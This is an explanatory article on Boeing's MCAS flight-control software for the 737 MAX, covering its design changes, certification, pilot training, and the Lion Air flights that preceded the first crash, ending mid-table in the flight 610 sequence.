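# MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: automation its pilots were not told about

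## The 737 MAX, MCAS and the people meant to supervise it

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of its single-aisle airliner. In certain conditions, it moves part of the aircraft's tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing left it out of the manuals that airline pilots used to learn to fly the MAX. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

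Boeing had counted on pilots to stop the software if it activated by mistake, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had accepted that assumption. Pilots supervised the automation in flight and the FAA supervised its design, but both knew less about it than Boeing did. The case therefore raises the question of whether a manufacturer that profits from automation also profits from keeping its supervisors uninformed about it.

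Much of what the public knows about the aircraft's development comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after 18 months of work, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The report reads in places like a prosecution. Boeing rejected the charge that it had hidden MCAS from the FAA or its customers. The documents the report quotes are harder to dispute than the staff's descriptions of them.

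### Pitch, trim and stall

Pitch is the up-or-down angle of an aircraft's nose, and pilots control it using surfaces on the tail. The elevator is a hinged flap along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. When a pilot pulls back on the control column, the elevator tilts up, the air presses the tail down and the nose rises. The main tail surface, the horizontal stabilizer, can also pivot, so that pilots don't have to keep pulling on the column during a long climb. The pilot uses a thumb switch to run an electric motor that moves the stabilizer until the aircraft holds the wanted pitch with no force on the column. Pilots call this trimming. A wheel in the cockpit turns as the stabilizer moves, and pilots can also crank it by hand. Once they flip the cutout switches, which remove electric power from the motor, they can trim only by cranking the wheel.

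The stabilizer is larger and stronger than the elevator. If it moves far enough nose-down, the elevator may not be able to counter it, even with the pilot pulling the column all the way back. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities that the FAA set up after the crashes, thought a closer look at MCAS during certification would probably have revealed this danger.

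Angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing or the aircraft. It differs from pitch, because an aircraft with its nose level can still have a high angle of attack if it is sinking fast and the air meets it from below. On the 737, a small vane on each side of the nose swings with the airflow and measures the angle. As the angle increases, the wing produces more lift, up to a limit. Beyond that, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and lift collapses, which is a stall. The usual remedy is to push the nose down until air flows properly over the wing again, but this is dangerous when a broken vane falsely indicates a stall close to the ground.

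Earlier 737s already had software that adjusted the trim automatically, so their pilots were used to seeing the trim wheel turn without their input. This software, the Speed Trim System, works while the pilots fly by hand, mainly at low speed and high thrust, as in the climb after take-off. To return the aircraft to the speed for which the crew trimmed it, the system trims nose-down when the aircraft slows and nose-up when it speeds up.

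Boeing described MCAS as an extension of Speed Trim, which was convenient and technically correct. The FAA's own later review also classes MCAS as part of that system. But Speed Trim responds to speed, while MCAS responds to angle of attack. The joint review also observed that MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how the column felt in the pilot's hands, a new use of the stabilizer on the 737.

### New engines on a 1967 design

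In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing did not plan to do the same at first. It had been studying a new small airliner since 2005, and in January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He said customers had trouble seeing the sense in a re-engined aircraft.

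That changed within months. In the spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. On 20 July 2011 American announced an order for 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos. It also pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had by then agreed to build. By the end of August Boeing had commitments for 496 of them.

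Time mattered at least as much as money in Boeing's choice to put new engines on the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated that a new aircraft would cost around $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion. Those are an outsider's estimates, but nobody doubts that a new aircraft would have cost more. It would have reached airlines years later, while Airbus took orders. Boeing had also delivered thousands of 737s to airlines whose pilots, mechanics and spare parts were all set up for the type.

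Boeing designed the airframe it kept for the MAX in the 1960s. It sat low because passengers then often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags into the hold by hand. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG (Next Generation), cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so larger ones would not fit in the same place. Boeing lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches and mounted the new engines further forward and higher. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts that this made the aircraft more likely to pitch up at high angles of attack, and that in one test manoeuvre the control column went slack where the rules require a smooth pull. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, found them insufficient and turned to software.

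### Certification as a variant

An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the FAA before airlines can fly it. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, as Boeing did for the MAX in January 2012. The MAX was therefore legally the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967.

Under what the FAA calls the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that takes this route must still meet current standards for the parts of the aircraft it changes and the areas those changes affect. It can ask for exceptions where a change leaves an area untouched, where compliance would add little to safety, or where compliance would be impractical. Boeing's June 2012 paper listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the 737 NG and briefly mentioned MCAS among the software changes. The FAA replied that the MAX was "a significant product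 level change" and would have to meet current rules wherever the agency did not grant an exception.

The exception for crew alerts shows how the process worked. Newer airliners have a central alerting system that displays faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 had none, and its existing alerts did not meet the current rule. In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing staff warned that full compliance would bring considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect pilot training. They planned to argue that compliance was impractical because its cost outweighed the gain in safety, and the FAA agreed.

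After the crashes, the Secretary of Transportation appointed a special committee, which asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft. It reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing omit features that a new aircraft would have needed. Given the exception just described, he has the stronger case on alerting systems, although it is less certain that such a system would have saved either flight. The joint review took a position between the two. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but not for their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew. MCAS was the kind of change that looks small when an engineer considers it alone.

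### What pilots had to learn

Because the MAX was still a 737, pilots of the 737 NG did not have to qualify on a new type. They needed only "differences training", which the FAA grades in five levels:

- Level A covers differences that a pilot should know about but that hardly affect how the systems work. Reading a bulletin or highlighted manual pages is enough, and nobody checks what the pilot has retained.
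- Level B covers minor differences in procedure. Pilots learn them from lectures, videos or a computer course and then take a test, which may be a self-test.
- Level C adds practice on a device that reproduces a particular system, for differences that affect part of a task.
- Level D requires a more capable training device, on which pilots can practise whole tasks and manoeuvres.
- Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

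Boeing wanted the required pilot training to be Level B at most and to take no more than 16 hours. The FAA approved a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours.

For airlines, the important distinction in pilot training is between computer courses and simulator sessions. A computer course can reach thousands of pilots at once, whereas a simulator trains one crew at a time. According to figures that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected, there were 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world in January 2020. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots, and Southwest Airlines had three for nearly 10,000. Simulators were scarce partly because Boeing had spent years telling airlines that they would not need them. Airlines that flew both generations of the 737 also wanted to be able to assign any 737 pilot to either one on any day. With a long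 queue for the simulator, only some of their pilots would have been able to fly the MAX. Boeing had agreed to compensate Southwest if its pilots could not fly both versions interchangeably.

Only the FAA could decide what level of training pilots needed. In July 2014, two years before the FAA's provisional decision, Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would need no simulator course to fly the MAX. After that, any feature the FAA considered new to pilots put Boeing's public promise at risk. This could have given Boeing an incentive to say little about MCAS. Whether anyone acted on that incentive has to be judged from the internal documents.

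### Employees who act for the regulator

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own staff, and the FAA has done so for more than fifty years. Other countries' regulators do the same. The case for delegation is that the engineers who know a system best usually work for the company that built it, and no public agency could hire enough of them. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities on their own aircraft.

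In principle, the applicant shows that a design complies with the rules and the FAA finds that it does. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives made that finding on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing paid them and they reported to its managers. There were about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Before 2005, people in this role worked as individual designees, each with a regular contact at the FAA. The FAA then moved to a system in which the company appoints and manages them, which put Boeing managers between many of the representatives and the agency's engineers.

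The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and to keep whatever was new or critical to safety. This division depends on someone telling the agency what is new. If the manufacturer presents a function as a small addition to an old system, the FAA has less reason to review it itself and may delegate the review to a Boeing employee.

### From launch to the last variants

The MAX is still in production, and the crashes still affect the certification of its newest versions. The FAA (2026) approved the smallest, the MAX 7, after what it described as almost a decade of review, and required changes to the flight-control software and the crew alerting system. The largest, the MAX 10, has an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor and 1,555 orders, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

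| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2011 | Boeing launches the re-engined 737 |
| 27 January 2012 | Boeing applies for an amended type certificate |
| 30 March 2016 | Boeing's programme leaders approve a redesign of MCAS; hours later Boeing asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agrees |
| 17 August 2016 | The FAA provisionally sets pilot training at Level B |
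| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the MAX 8 |
| May 2017 | Malindo Air, a Malaysian airline, carries the first passengers |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes; regulators ground the MAX within days |
| January 2020 | Boeing recommends simulator training for all MAX pilots |
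| November 2020 | The FAA allows the MAX to fly again |
| 3 August 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 7 |
| 20 October 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 10 |

### What the evidence can settle

Accounts of the crashes often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether Boeing designed MCAS badly, whether it hid MCAS and from whom, and whether pilots who knew about the software would have saved the aircraft. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were inconsistent about whether Boeing hid MCAS. The press release for their report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), announces a "Culture of Concealment", but in the report itself they accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, or even from some airlines, and accuse the company of playing it down.

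Design records can settle most of the argument about engineering, including what changed and when. Flight recorders record what the aircraft and crews did, but not what the same crews would have done with better information. Simulator tests give better evidence of that, although pilots in a test expect something to go wrong. The Ethiopian crash came four months after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, which suggests that disclosure alone would not have been enough.

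The evidence about motive comes from Boeing's internal messages, which are candid but were written by a limited number of people. Reviews of the certification establish what information reached the FAA and in what form. Costs and penalties show how large the incentive was, but they don't prove that anyone acted on it. The repaired MAX and other aircraft with similar software show what Boeing could have built and explained at the time. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the case in arguments about automation and oversight. Their work can test how widely the lesson applies, but it adds no facts about the crashes.

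## How MCAS worked and how it changed during development

The MAX tended to pitch up at high angles of attack because of its engine casings, called nacelles. A nacelle produces some lift when air meets it from below, and because the nacelles are ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, this lift tips the nose up. Larger nacelles produce more lift, and mounting them further forward gives it more leverage. According to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, this lift apparently reduced the force a pilot needed on the column to pitch up.

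The effect reinforces itself because the nacelles produce more lift as the nose rises and the angle of attack increases, so the pilot can pull less and still keep the nose rising. Boeing's engineers saw this in wind-tunnel data at high angles of attack and medium speeds. They described it in an internal list of requirements for MCAS, which they revised several times between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published two versions of the list with the record of a hearing in October 2019.

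### Why a lighter column was a certification problem

Test pilots look for this behaviour in a wind-up turn, in which they bank the aircraft and steadily tighten the turn. This takes more and more lift. The load factor is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight, and the limit for an airliner is 2.5 g. In a normal aircraft, each increase in load factor takes a harder pull, so pilots can feel how hard they are manoeuvring. If the column goes light partway through, the same pull tightens the turn more than the pilot intended, and the aircraft may move towards a stall or a dangerous load on its structure.

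American rules forbid a control column so light that pilots might over-control the aircraft. The FAA's guidance accepts a pull of at least 50 pounds at the load limit, and any tendency to pitch up should be mild and easy to control. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down during a turn, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold the turn.

In Boeing's simulator, MCAS made the control column suitably heavier, but the aircraft still pitched up too much around the point where the wing begins to shake before a stall. Boeing added an aerodynamic change and judged the combination good enough. In flight tests of the MAX 9, a longer version, column force in wind-up turns was still marginal when the load was towards the tail. Boeing considered that aircraft certifiable but adjusted MCAS for the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

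### Stall prevention or column feel

Many accounts call MCAS an anti-stall system, a description Boeing has avoided. Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* says the company designed MCAS to improve pitch stability in unusual conditions, so that the MAX "feels and flies like other 737s". The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) also says MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. By contrast, Gregory Travis, a software engineer and private pilot, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that Boeing had built a "dynamically unstable airframe" and used software to mask the fault. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quoted him with approval.

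The best evidence comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which investigated why the aircraft needed MCAS. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes flight tests in which the MAX stayed stable after losing MCAS and could continue to a safe landing. Travis was therefore wrong about the airframe. But EASA also found that the MAX needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stall demonstrations and pitch control.

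Boeing's public description of MCAS as a way to make the MAX handle like older 737s was accurate but incomplete. MCAS was more than a convenience for airlines, because Boeing needed it to certify the aircraft. Boeing knew this by 2014, when its staff told Southwest Airlines that the function was required for certification and that it made the MAX handle like the previous generation.

Column feel and stall behaviour overlap as reasons for MCAS, because the rules require the pilot to keep pulling right through the approach to a stall and forbid any abnormal pitch-up. MCAS helped the aircraft meet those requirements, but it did not take over and prevent the stall. The MAX could fly safely without MCAS, so a fault that disabled it was much less dangerous than one that activated it.

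### What triggered MCAS and what it did

Boeing explained the logic to the FAA in a presentation in December 2018, after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the slides, which together with the list of requirements give this sequence:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing. Engaging the autopilot disabled the function.
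2. Software calculated the angle of attack from a vane reading, the airspeed and the rate at which the nose was pitching. It compared the result with a threshold that varied with Mach number, which is speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.
3. Above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, the rate that Speed Trim used with the flaps down. The size of the movement depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. Its limit was 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and 0.65 degrees at high ones.
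4. Once the angle of attack fell half a degree below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
5. If the pilot used the thumb switch to trim, MCAS stopped. After the pilot released the switch, MCAS treated the new stabilizer position as its starting point. If the angle of attack was still too high, it could make another full movement.

This sequence was reasonable when the vane worked. The nose came down, the angle of attack fell and MCAS reversed the trim it had applied. If the vane was stuck at a high reading, MCAS never reversed the trim. It could also apply more nose-down trim each time the pilot corrected it, with a limit on each movement but none on the total.

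### The redesign of March 2016

The first version of MCAS was much weaker than the later one. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it activated only at higher speeds, and only when the angle of attack and load factor were both high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. That was enough for high-speed wind-up turns, which airline pilots seldom have reason to fly.

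Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near the stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's engineers presented a remedy to the programme's leaders in Everett, Washington, and the leaders approved it. The new version differed in three ways:

| | First version | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range | Higher speeds only | Mach 0.20 to 0.84 |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high load factor | High angle of attack at any load factor |
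| Largest single movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees at low Mach, 0.65 at high Mach |
| Time to make it at 0.27 degrees a second | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

Boeing dropped the load-factor condition because an aircraft can stall slowly with its wings level, at close to 1 g, and the condition would have kept MCAS inactive when Boeing now wanted it to act. Boeing increased the stabilizer movement to compensate for lower speed. Aerodynamic force varies with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabilizer must move about four times as far for the same effect, which is close to the ratio of the new limit to the old one.

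But the load-factor condition had also protected the aircraft from a faulty angle-of-attack vane. Such a vane can falsely indicate a high angle of attack, but it can't increase the load factor. In an ordinary climb at about 1 g, a false reading alone should not have triggered the first version of MCAS, but it could trigger the second.

Setting the limit by Mach number also had a drawback at low altitude, where the air is dense enough to exert strong forces on the tail even at low Mach numbers. In a standard atmosphere, the dynamic pressure on an aircraft at Mach 0.4 near sea level is slightly higher than on one cruising at Mach 0.78 at 35,000 feet. A stabilizer movement that Boeing intended for slow flight could therefore have a powerful effect in a fast climb after take-off.

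The programme's chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved the redesign. He later told congressional staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### One vane at a time

MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack vanes on each flight and alternated between them from one flight to the next. It did not compare their readings, so the other vane gave no protection against a fault in the one in use.

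Birds and airport equipment can hit the angle-of-attack vanes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases of vane damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. In at least 25 cases in the United States, Canada and Europe, the damage set off cockpit alerts or caused emergencies. The MAX's designers therefore had good reason to expect that vanes would sometimes break. Boeing had already used at least two vanes for a version of MCAS on a military tanker.

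EASA concluded that Boeing missed the risk of relying on one source of data because of weaknesses in its safety process, and that the resulting design was unsafe. But Boeing's emails show that some engineers had asked about this risk. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation." In June 2016, when another asked what would happen with faulty angle-of-attack data, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

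The colleague was wrong, because software can shut down for bad data only if it can detect that the data is bad. A vane that has failed completely may send no signal or an impossible value, but one that reads 20 degrees too high can send a plausible value. MCAS would have needed a second measurement to detect that error. Some of Boeing's engineers had seen the risk, but the company then misjudged it.

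### The warning from a test flight

Boeing also saw the resetting problem before certification. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying a slow manoeuvre found that MCAS kept working against his attempts to trim. An engineer who studied the data complained of MCAS's "ratchiness" and asked for a formal problem report. When another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague thought not, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabilizer would end up far from where they needed it.

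At a meeting on 22 June, participants recorded that MCAS "would take out whatever trim was input" at that speed. They agreed to raise the angle of attack at which it triggered, which they called an "easy fix". They also considered false angle-of-attack readings and decided against a redesign, partly because they thought MCAS caused little movement compared with other systems' reactions. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had expected crews to handle repeated activation with familiar techniques.

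Raising the angle-of-attack threshold dealt with the test pilot's complaint, because his vane was working and the aircraft could now fly that manoeuvre without activating MCAS. A vane stuck well above the threshold could still activate it. The resetting logic did not change.

### How repeated movements add up

Suppose a vane is stuck at a high reading and the aircraft is flying at a Mach number that lets MCAS move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees a second, the first movement takes about 9.3 seconds. The pilot then trims nose-up with the thumb switch and lets go, and MCAS starts again from the new position. The table gives the net nose-down movement, in degrees, after each correction.

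| Completed cycles | Pilot cancels all of each movement | Pilot cancels half | Pilot taps the switch and cancels almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The stabilizer would reach its mechanical stop well before 10 degrees, so it could not move as far as the largest totals, which are what MCAS would command. If a pilot reverses half of each movement, two MCAS cycles shift the stabilizer as far as one full cycle with no correction. MCAS moves the stabilizer for less than 19 seconds in total during those two cycles.

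Pilots who fully reverse each MCAS movement keep control of the trim, but they have to keep doing it. If they wait for each movement to finish, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim each time before they correct it. They can interrupt MCAS earlier if they recognise what is happening.

A brief tap on the trim switch was worse than not trimming at all. If the pilot never touched the switch and the vane stayed at the same high reading, MCAS would move the stabilizer once, by 2.5 degrees, and stop. A tap reset MCAS, so it could move the stabilizer again from its new position. Pilots who did not know about the reset had no reason to expect this.

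Before the redesign, when the limit was 0.6 degrees, a pilot who cancelled half of each movement would have lost 1.2 degrees after four cycles, instead of 5. Four repetitions would have been less serious than a single uncorrected movement of 2.5 degrees under the new limit.

### Why pulling the column did not stop it

When an aircraft's nose drops unexpectedly, pilots naturally pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this also stopped the electric trim. Satcom Guru's blog post *Stabilizer Trim* (2018) describes switches at the base of the 737 NG's control column that cut off the trim when the pilot moved the column far enough in the opposite direction. Boeing kept this protection for Speed Trim on the MAX but bypassed it for MCAS.

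MCAS had to bypass the column switches, which would otherwise have stopped its nose-down trim when the pilot pulled back. It was designed to trim against that pull in a wind-up turn or an approach to a stall. The switches alone could not distinguish a pilot tightening a turn from one trying to counter a false activation.

Boeing's presentation to the FAA, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published, compares the effect of the pilot's controls on the two functions:

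| Pilot's action | Effect on Speed Trim | Effect on MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the column against nose-down trim | Stops it | None |
| Uses the thumb switch | Overrides it | Overrides it |
| Flips the cutout switches | Stops it | Stops it |
| Turns the trim wheel by hand | Overrides it | Overrides it |

Only the first row differs, but it lists the action pilots were most likely to take first. They could still raise the nose with the elevator for a while, but they would have to pull harder as the stabilizer moved. The Air Current's *What is the Boeing 737 Max Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System?* reproduces part of the description that pilots received in November 2018, which made clear that moving the column would not stop the trim.

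Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that this broke with some 60 years of practice dating back to the Boeing 707, and undermined Boeing's assumption that a pilot would stop a runaway stabilizer before it moved far. The criticism is sound, because Boeing could expect a quick pull on the control column to limit an ordinary runaway, but for MCAS the pilot also had to trim or find the cutout switches.

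Flipping those switches on the MAX stopped MCAS for good, but it also disabled the thumb switch, so the pilots could trim only with the hand-cranked wheel. On the 737 NG, one of the two switches isolated only the automatic commands, so a pilot could stop those and still trim with the thumb switch. On the MAX, it was therefore better to trim the stabilizer back before flipping the switches, and this order mattered far more to a pilot who knew that MCAS would start again.

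### The design against Boeing's own requirements

Boeing had required that MCAS "shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it "shall not interfere with dive recovery". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the design failed both requirements in both crashes. At the 2019 hearing, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, acknowledged that when the crews did not counter MCAS with trim, as Boeing had assumed they would, it put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

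Boeing could reply that these two requirements described MCAS in normal operation. It had a separate requirement for failures, which had to be less likely the more severe its pilots had rated them in a simulator. On that reading, a crash after a broken vane would show that Boeing had misjudged the failure, but not necessarily that it had violated the other two requirements.

The June 2016 test flight weakens that defence. The vane was working, yet MCAS kept undoing the pilot's trim, and it is hard to call that anything but objectionable interaction. Those at the meeting nevertheless recorded "no real requirement violation". The column bypass was also in tension with the dive recovery requirement from the start, because pilots recover from a dive by pulling back and Boeing had designed MCAS so that pulling back would not stop the trim.

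Federal rules set a looser standard. Pilots must be able to counter a failure of an automatic system without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching it off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. Boeing reproduced these rules in its safety analysis of the trim system, which the FAA (2022) later published. Boeing could argue that it had met them because pilots could switch MCAS off with the cutout switches, even though moving the control column did not stop it.

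The same rules require a clear warning of any failure that could become unsafe if the pilot were unaware of it. Boeing also wrote in its own list that the crew should be alerted to MCAS failures. In November 2012 its engineers had planned a cockpit indicator for one such failure, MCAS not activating when needed, but Boeing left it off the aircraft. The indicator would not have identified a false activation. During one, the pilots would have seen the trim wheel turning, as it often did on a 737, and felt the column getting heavier.

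## What the flight recorders and accident investigations show

Three crews faced false MCAS activations on passenger flights between October 2018 and March 2019. The first crew flew a Lion Air aircraft in the evening and landed safely, and the second flew the same aircraft the next morning. The fullest account of both flights is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. Search teams recovered the aircraft's two recorders from the Java Sea. The data recorder covered 19 flights, so investigators could follow the fault from its beginning.

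### A broken sensor and its replacement

On 26 October 2018, warning flags for speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display during a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia. The problem came and went over the next few flights, often starting in the cold air at cruising altitude. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of the nose.

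The replacement angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft's computers had recognised the old sensor's data as invalid and displayed warning flags. The new sensor sent a steady, plausible value, so the aircraft could not detect the fault, and the data recorder shows no sensor-failure indication on either of the next two flights.

Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had worked on the replacement sensor before Lion Air got it. Investigators visited the company and found that its test device had a "relative" setting that was not in the manufacturer's procedure. They showed that leaving the device on that setting could build a constant error into a sensor, and that the final checks would not detect it. KNKT treated this as a possible explanation for the replacement sensor's error.

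The installation test in Denpasar should have detected the error. When investigators fitted another MAX with a sensor that was off by about 33 degrees, an approved version of the test detected the error. KNKT could not establish that the Denpasar engineer had performed the test properly.

The MAX's certified design included a cockpit alert, "AOA DISAGREE", which appears when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the software, which Boeing had bought from a subcontractor, displayed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake soon after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and left the correction for the next software update. KNKT thought that a crew who saw the alert would most likely have written it in the maintenance log, and that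 the repair procedure for it would have led engineers to the sensor.

### The flight from Denpasar to Jakarta

Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar on the evening of 28 October with 182 passengers. An off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX sat in the cockpit's spare seat. The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer, and he mentioned it when he briefed his crew.

Just after take-off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. At about 400 feet the captain saw a message that the two airspeed readings disagreed. He kept the nose at 15 degrees and the engines at take-off thrust, and handed control to the first officer. He then compared both displays with the standby instrument and worked out that his own was wrong.

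As the crew accelerated and raised the flaps, the aircraft failed to climb properly three times. When the captain looked down for his checklists, the off-duty pilot told him the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose and retrim. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down on its own a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After three of these movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided he had a runaway stabilizer and flipped the cutout switches about eight minutes after departure.

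A few minutes later he restored the power, but the nose-down trim returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed with the hand-cranked wheel for the rest of the flight.

According to KNKT, the captain chose to cut the power. The off-duty pilot, whom an ordinary crew would not have, noticed the dive and later shared the work by watching the flight path, listening to controllers and making sure the crew skipped nothing on the checklists.

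This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's assumption that pilots could stop a false activation with a procedure they already knew. None of the three pilots had a manual that described MCAS. But the captain needed several nose-down movements to recognise the problem, and he attributed it to the wrong system. He reported to the airline that the Speed Trim System, the closest match among the automatic trim functions in his manual, was "running to the wrong direction".

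He then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still running. None of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 in which the stick shaker activated. Crews turned back or diverted on 24 of them and continued on five, including this one. KNKT called the decision to continue after a runaway stabilizer "highly unusual".

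The captain reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for control-column feel in the maintenance log. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. Overnight an engineer in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, tested the system and released the aircraft. The procedures for the faults in the log did not require him to check the sensor's readings. The captain had also filed a separate safety report. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

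KNKT attributed the incomplete log entry to the captain's incomplete understanding of how the faults were connected. Boeing's silence about MCAS may have done as much harm to the reporting of the faults as it did to the handling of the aircraft. A captain who knew that the MAX had software that could trim nose-down on the reading of one vane, and that an engineer had replaced a vane that day, would have had good reason to suspect the new part. This is an inference, and the log entry also fell short of the airline's existing rules.

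### Lion Air flight 610

The captain of the next flight was 31 and had more than 5,000 hours on the 737. The first officer was 41 and had more than 4,000. The captain had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his original schedule. The voice recorder captured no discussion of the aircraft's earlier faults.

They took off at 6.20 a.m. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and alerts followed for disagreeing airspeed readings and then disagreeing altitude readings. The first officer asked what was wrong and whether the captain wanted to return, but the captain did not answer. The captain then asked for the "memory items" for unreliable airspeed, steps that pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not perform them, and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the written checklist.

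MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps had fully retracted. It ran for about 10 seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up. Because MCAS worked only with the flaps up, extending them stopped it, and the aircraft was manageable for more than two and a half minutes. The flaps were then retracted again, without any recorded discussion between the pilots.

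No one can tell whether the captain had connected the flaps with the dive. If he had known how MCAS worked, he would have had a simple reason to leave them extended. When investigators recreated the fault in Boeing's simulator, crews who kept the flaps at their take-off setting completed the checklists and returned to the airport without significant trouble.

After the second retraction, MCAS trimmed nose-down at least 26 times in less than six and a half minutes. The pilots trimmed nose-up at least 34 times but never used the cutout switches. For the first five minutes, the captain usually let MCAS run for a few seconds and then held the thumb switch until the aircraft was roughly back in trim. Meanwhile, the first officer read the airspeed checklist and answered controllers, who repeatedly gave him new headings. The captain also called for an engineer who was travelling on board, although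 the engineer had told him before departure that he was not qualified on the MAX.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. In the published excerpts of the recording, the captain did not warn him about the trim, which was at 5.4 units just before the next MCAS activation. Lower numbers on this cockpit scale mean more nose-down trim. The table shows what followed.

| Start of MCAS movement | Duration | Trim position reached | First officer's nose-up trim before the next movement | Pull on his column |
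|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | not stated |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two inputs | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

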